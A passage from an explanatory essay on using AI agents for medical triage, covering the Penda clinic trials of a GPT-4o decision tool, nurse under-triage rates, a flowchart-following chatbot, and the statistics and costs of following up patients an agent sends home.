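Staff at Michigan were able to make up for much of what version 1 missed because they were already looking after the patients. If an AI agent turns a patient away, staff no longer see that patient. The patient may call again, or a relative may insist on going to hospital, but these safeguards depend on people without medical training noticing that the advice was wrong.

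Penda's clinics provide the best evidence on how clinicians and a language model work together. The first study by Korom and colleagues covered nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda randomly gave half its clinicians access to AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and employed some of the researchers.

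In the first month, the tool barely changed what clinicians did. They left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as colleagues for whom the software recorded warnings without showing them. After Penda coached its staff, made the software faster and told clinicians how they compared with their peers, the share fell to 20%.

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether patients were better off when clinicians used the tool. It randomized 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, which again used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days.

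| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or a small harm. Neither study tested a newer model.

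The trial also shows a weakness in relying on clinicians as a safeguard, since they sometimes overrule good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated the model's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92%, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72%.

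That finding is weaker support for an agent acting alone than it looks. The experts reviewed only visits in which the model had flagged a problem, so the sample leaves out visits where there was nothing to flag and visits where the model missed a problem. Clinicians also saw the 42 pieces of questionable advice before any of it could affect a patient, which gave them a chance to reject it. They would not have had that chance if an agent had acted on the advice directly.

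None of these studies randomized patients to an agent that could turn them away without a clinician's approval, so the effect of full delegation on patients remains unmeasured.

### Human triage also goes wrong

To judge agents fairly, we need to compare them with the people they would replace. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency*, examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. Nurses assigned each patient one of five levels of urgency, and the researchers compared that level with what happened next, such as whether the patient needed a ventilator, intensive care or several kinds of test.

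Nurses rated urgency too low in 3.3% of visits and too high in 28.9%. They recognised only 66% of critically ill patients as high-priority. The researchers classed about 58,000 visits as seriously under-triaged, or three every two days at each hospital. The rate of under-triage varied threefold between hospitals. Black patients accounted for 15% of all visits and 18% of the under-triaged ones.

If nurses miss a third of critically ill patients, an agent could improve on them without being perfect. But the 66% can't be compared directly with the chatbot results, because Sax and colleagues judged the triage of real patients by the treatment they later received, while the chatbot studies compared answers to written cases with what guidelines and physicians recommend. A direct comparison would have an agent and a nurse assess the same patients, with both judged by the same outcomes.

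The California study also shows why the consequences of an error differ. The under-triaged patients sat in a waiting room and eventually saw a doctor, which is how the researchers could recognise the mistakes at all. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* uses the same records to compare how long under-triaged and correctly triaged patients with a brain hemorrhage, a torn aorta or a major heart attack waited for key tests.

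Emergency departments lose some outcome data even without AI. Sax and colleagues had to exclude patients who left before a clinician saw them, and some of those patients probably had serious illnesses. Telephone nurses have long advised callers to stay at home, often without finding out what happened to them. A supporter of AI agents can reasonably ask why agents should meet a standard that hospitals never set for human triage.

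An AI agent repeats its mistakes on a larger scale than a nurse does. If one nurse underrates asthma, that nurse's patients are at risk, but a colleague on the next shift may do better. ChatGPT Health gave the same inadequate advice in 15 of the 16 variants of one asthma case, and an agent with that weakness would give it at every site, day and night. This consistency also makes follow-up more valuable, because a hospital that discovers the error can correct it everywhere at once. Hospitals would learn a good deal from following up their nurses' decisions too, and they would need those results to compare nurses fairly with agents.

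### The cost of waiting

Delay also harms patients. Sax and colleagues cite research that links long waits in emergency departments to more deaths and hospital admissions. If an agent frees nurses to see sick patients sooner, it might save more people than it harms, even with a higher rate of missed cases. In a region with no nurse to answer the telephone, patients may get no triage without an agent.

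Suppose an agent handles 100,000 patients a year, preventing 40 deaths by shortening waits and causing 10 by wrongly advising patients to stay at home. The hospital should keep using it, but should stop if those numbers are reversed. The hospital can see the shorter waits on its dashboard within a week, but it can see the deaths at home only if somebody looks for them. Without follow-up, it will tend to keep using the agent whether or not the agent prevents more deaths than it causes.

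The harm from waiting is therefore a good reason to try agents, though not to skip the follow-up. It does justify a more lenient rule where the need is greatest. A clinic with no other triage could reasonably start using an agent with a small follow-up sample and enlarge the sample later.

### Agents whose work is cheap to check

Some agents leave a record that makes their reasoning easier to inspect than a sepsis score's. Researchers at the University of California San Diego built a chatbot that follows 100 medical flowcharts from the American Medical Association. *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that one agent selects the flowchart, another interprets the patient's answers and a third puts the questions into everyday language. In more than 30,000 simulated conversations, the chatbot chose the right flowchart about 84% of the time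 and followed the steps correctly more than 99% of the time.

A reviewer can check such a conversation in a minute or two by comparing it with the flowchart. The choice of flowchart is also worth checking, because about one conversation in six in the test began with the wrong one, and following the wrong flowchart carefully may still lead to the wrong advice. Some of these errors are probably harmless, since two related flowcharts can both send the patient to a doctor the same day.

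Software can do part of the checking. At Penda, Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the notes. Its ratings of how well clinicians had taken the patient's history were within one point of a doctor's 87% of the time, while two doctors were that close 78% of the time. But its ratings put AI Consult's reduction in treatment errors at 22%, compared with the doctors' 13%. A language model that grades another model from the same company may be biased toward the same kinds of answers, so a hospital would want doctors to check some of the grades.

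Checks like these cover the process of care but not its outcome. In Penda's first study, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors, and in the second they wrote better notes, but the second study found no clear reduction in treatment failure. A hospital that had looked only at the notes would have been confident of a benefit that the trial could not confirm. Hospitals should review transcripts every day because this can catch obvious mistakes quickly, but they also need to track patient outcomes.

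### What follow-up costs

Suppose a hospital follows up 600 randomly chosen patients whom its AI agent told to stay at home. It counts a serious miss whenever a patient needed emergency care for the same problem within a week, and it finds none.

The agent may still make serious mistakes even if the hospital finds none among 600 patients. If the true rate of serious misses is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.5%, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. When no misses are found, dividing 3 by the number of patients gives approximately the same upper bound. With one miss, the bound would be 0.8%.

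To put a price on this, assume that:

- a nurse costs $60 an hour and a physician $150, including overheads
- each follow-up takes a nurse 15 minutes, for the calls and a look at the patient's records
- one follow-up in 20 raises a concern that takes a physician 20 minutes to review
- each patient whom the agent sends home without help saves a nurse 10 minutes, or $10

Following up 600 patients then takes 150 nurse hours and 10 physician hours, which cost $10,500. The agent covers that cost by handling 1,050 patients.

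| Patients followed up, no serious miss | Upper bound on serious misses | Cost | Patients needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | $1,050 | 105 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $5,250 | 525 |
| 600 | 0.5% | $10,500 | 1,050 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $52,500 | 5,250 |

A service that sends home 12,000 patients a year saves $120,000 in nursing time. One check of 600 patients would use 9% of that, and quarterly checks would use 35%. A small practice that sends home 1,000 patients a year saves $10,000, less than the cost of one check. Small practices could share the expense, but a pooled result can hide one bad site. If the 600 patients were split equally among eight sites, each site would have 75, and its upper bound would be 3.9%.

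A miss rate of 0.5% would allow up to 60 serious misses a year in a service that sends 12,000 patients home. Whether that is good enough depends on how many callers are seriously ill. If 1% of all callers have an emergency, an agent that chose at random whom to send home would miss an average of six in a sample of 600. It would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of missing none, so a sample with no misses would be good evidence of skill. If only 0.3% of callers have an emergency, the same random agent would miss none about one time in six.

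Patients who don't answer the telephone are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Penda's routine calls eight days after a visit reached only 38.5% of patients. At that rate, a hospital would have to call 1,558 people to reach 600, and those who didn't answer might include the ones in intensive care. If a hospital samples 600 patients and loses track of six, all six could have been serious misses, a rate of 1%. Staff therefore need to look for the missing patients in hospital and death records.

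Good follow-up is possible even where money is short. The trial by Agweyu and colleagues, which had funding and staff to track patients, lost only 90 of 9,702 to follow-up after 14 days. The clinics and the city were the same as in the earlier study, so the trial team's effort to find people probably explains the difference.

The agent could make the first calls itself. If automated calls reached 70% of the 600 patients at negligible cost, nurses would have to trace only the other 180, and the total would fall from $10,500 to $4,200. A hospital could also give appointments to a random sample of the patients whom the agent had told to stay at home. At 15 minutes of a physician's time each, 600 such appointments would cost $22,500. Physicians would find illnesses that the patients had not noticed, before the delay caused harm.

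### Which decisions need it

The case for follow-up is strong when an agent tells people they need no care or delays their care by days, and weaker when a clinician is still watching the patient. An agent that can only raise a patient's priority above the level the nurse assigned does not send anyone away, although in a crowded department each patient who moves up makes others wait longer. An agent that schedules routine blood pressure checks can do little harm by booking one two days later.

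Hospitals can also delegate in stages. An agent might first run in silent mode while nurses continue to make the decisions, so the hospital could compare the two on the same callers. The agent could then take over the kinds of complaint it had triaged well, such as minor rashes, while nurses kept chest pain and breathing trouble. ChatGPT Health made no errors on stroke but 28 on asthma, which suggests that hospitals should approve an agent for specific complaints rather than on an overall score.

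A hospital has to budget for follow-up before the agent starts, because once it has cut its triage staff, it no longer has the nurses to make follow-up calls or to take over if the results are bad. The hospital also sees the savings at once, while a patient harmed by a missed case may never connect the harm with the agent. European duties to monitor emergency triage systems do not apply until December 2027, so for now the hospital's contract with the vendor is the most practical way to settle who pays. The contract could reserve a fixed share of the savings for follow-up, require notice before the vendor changes the model, and return triage calls to nurses if serious misses exceed an agreed limit.
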